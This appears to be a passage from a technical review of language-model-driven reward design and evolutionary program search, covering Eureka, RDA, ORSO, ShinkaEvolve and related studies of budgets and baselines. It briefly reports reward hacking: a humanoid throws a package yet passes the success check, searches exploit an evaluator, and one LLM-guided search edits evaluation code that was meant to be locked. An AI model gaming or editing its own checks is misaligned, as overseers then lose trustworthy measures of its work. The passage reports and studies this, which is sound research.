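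Eureka still needs a person to supply the fitness function. LEARN-Opt, a system from 2025, instead has a language model derive the performance measures from a description of the robot and the task. Its developers report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, but they also found that a typical candidate fails, so the method needs several searches to find a good one. A mistake in the derived measures affects every comparison in the search.

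Even a correct fitness function can leave out something people want. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a simulated humanoid to push a package gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package there and still passed the success check. Their Reward Design Agent (RDA) divides the instruction into subtasks, trains a policy on each candidate reward, and has GPT-5 watch videos of the results. GPT-5 scores every subtask, describes what went wrong, and then revises the subtasks and the reward code.

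In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest on the package instead of using its hands. The revised reward multiplied the term for moving the package forward by a term that requires contact with both hands, so pushing with the chest no longer earned any reward for progress.

Lee and colleagues compared four rewards on 12 tabletop tasks. They measured success with the benchmark's own check, and alignment with GPT-4.1's ratings of how well videos of the robot followed the instruction.

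| Reward | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, otherwise 0 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hand-written | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The reward in the top row is the success check itself. It did far worse than any of the designed rewards, even when judged by that same check, because a robot that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from.

On four harder tasks with a humanoid, RDA's alignment was 0.70 and Eureka's 0.47, while RDA's success rate of 0.42 was slightly below Eureka's. The alignment measure is somewhat biased towards RDA, because RDA selects rewards using a language model's judgement of videos and a related model gives the final rating. Eureka selects by numbers alone. The success rate doesn't have this bias, and it is about equal for the two methods. The package example still suggests the difference in behaviour is real.

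The hand-written rewards came with the benchmarks, while RDA trained 20 policies per search on the tabletop tasks and 40 on the humanoid ones. On two representative tasks, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight increased RDA's average success rate from 0.20 to 1.0.

### Dividing a training budget among rewards

Training a policy to the end on every candidate reward wastes most of the budget on unpromising rewards. ORSO (Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization, 2024) trains in short stretches. After each stretch, it measures the policy's fitness and chooses which reward to continue with.

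One of its selection rules gives each reward $i$ a penalty $d_i$, which starts equal for all, and counts the stretches $n_i$ it has received. The rule always continues with the reward that has the smallest value of

$$d_i \sqrt{n_i}$$

If a reward's policy does worse than another policy already has, by more than noise would explain, the rule doubles that reward's penalty, $d_i$. The rule keeps the penalty times the square root of training time roughly equal across rewards, so a reward with twice the penalty gets about a quarter as much training, and one with four times the penalty gets about a sixteenth. A poor reward is never ruled out completely. In the reported experiments, ORSO needed up to eight times less computation than earlier methods and found rewards about as good as those written by experts.

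Fitness after brief training is a proxy for fitness after full training, and it penalizes rewards that start slowly, as the test-driven rewards for simulated movement did. ORSO can return to such a reward later, unlike a method that eliminates candidates after one short trial.

### Comparing evolution with simpler searches

A good final program doesn't show that evolution was necessary, because the same model might have written an equally good one if asked many times. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, cite their own audit of 27 systems that revise the code or settings of recommendation and ranking software. None was compared with a random search on the same budget, or with one that restarts from the original program each time, and none reported how much results on a sealed test set varied between repeated searches.

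Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The simpler baseline samples programs independently from Gemini 2.5 Pro and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those with high scores. ShinkaEvolve uses models from the same family.

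Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential baseline did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these counts could change with more runs, but they are still good evidence that its extra components gave no large advantage here. On a problem about placing spheres in 11 dimensions, however, AlphaEvolve reached 593, far above the 438 of both baselines and ShinkaEvolve's 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the cause of this gap is unclear.

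The way people stated the problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs with hints and in one of three runs without them.

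Evolution did better in other comparisons. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) searched for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method. All three evolutionary versions kept improving with more proposals, while prompting alone improved little after its initial proposals.

### What a program inherits

To test a single component of evolution, Yang and Shi compared starting each edit from the best program so far with starting from the original. In 1,750 runs on nine tasks, they also varied how much the model saw of its failures. Two of the tasks involve writing code, one to convert written durations, such as "1h 30m", into seconds and the other to convert data sizes into bytes. The original programs handle only a few simple formats.

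The search used 24 examples to choose the best program and a separate 24 to measure that program's accuracy once at the end. Each run allowed 12 evaluations, and the table shows averages over ten runs.

| Each edit starts from | Feedback to the model | Durations | Data sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | None | 63.3% | 73.8% |
| The original | First four failures | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| The original | Summary of all failures | 63.7% | 87.5% |
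| The best so far | First four failures | 96.3% | 92.9% |

For durations, showing the model four failures worked worse than showing it none, because it concentrated on the formats in those failures and left out others it would otherwise have included. Starting from the best program avoids this, because once the program handles a format, its examples leave the list of failures and others replace them. Over a whole run, this showed the model about half of the duration examples, compared with a sixth when it always started from the original program.

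Yang and Shi acknowledge that the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of keeping the code that works from the effect of seeing new failures. Their tasks also favour accumulation, because they withheld rules that the model could learn only from feedback. On two public benchmarks, which involve writing prompts instead of programs, the average gain was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 23.8 on the seven main tasks. The held-out examples use the same formats as the search examples, so they test new inputs but not new rules.

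These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues. A program for a mathematical problem can run its own numerical search, so a single good draft may produce most of the result. In Yang and Shi's tasks, no single draft can contain rules that the model hasn't seen yet. Even Gideoni and colleagues' sequential baseline lets the model build on earlier programs, and it did better than independent sampling.

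Building on earlier programs also has limits. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which evolved rules for what a language model discards from its working memory, found that the search refined its starting program but didn't discover very different designs, so it recommends starting from a program that is already good. Zhang and colleagues studied 72,000 candidates by 15 language models and similarly found that the best searches made frequent small improvements, and that unusual programs helped only when the search stayed close to good ones. How often a search improved on its best score predicted its final result better than the model's initial ability did, though this is partly true by definition because those improvements add up to the final result.

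### What an equal budget has to cover

The ranking of search strategies on one budget may not hold on another. Oved and colleagues ran 40 independent searches of 200 rounds for each strategy on five tasks, then calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of searches and rounds. On a task of planning data transfers between cloud regions, the EvoX strategy was the worst of three with one search and the best with 40. Some strategies also stopped improving early, so starting another search would have been a better use of the budget than continuing.

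The ranking with all 40 searches is uncertain because it depends on the single best program from each strategy. On the transaction task, it mainly reflects which strategy exploited the evaluator most. Longer searches create more opportunities for such exploitation. In the work on discarding memory, one search had begun to edit evaluation code that was supposed to be locked by round 1,264.

Researchers also differ in what they hold equal when comparing methods. Gideoni and colleagues fixed the money spent on the language model, Oved and colleagues the number of proposals, and Liu and colleagues the number of real evaluations. When evaluations take a lot of compute, a fair budget has to include the smaller trials as well as the full ones. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) did this when testing RecRSI, a method for improving recommendation software that tries each edit in a short training run before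 a full one. Every method got an hour of GPU time, including short trials and failed jobs. RecRSI's recommendations scored 8.7% higher than those of Self-EvolveRec, one of its competitors, with an interval that barely excludes zero. That interval comes from resampling the users in the test set, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if both searches ran again.
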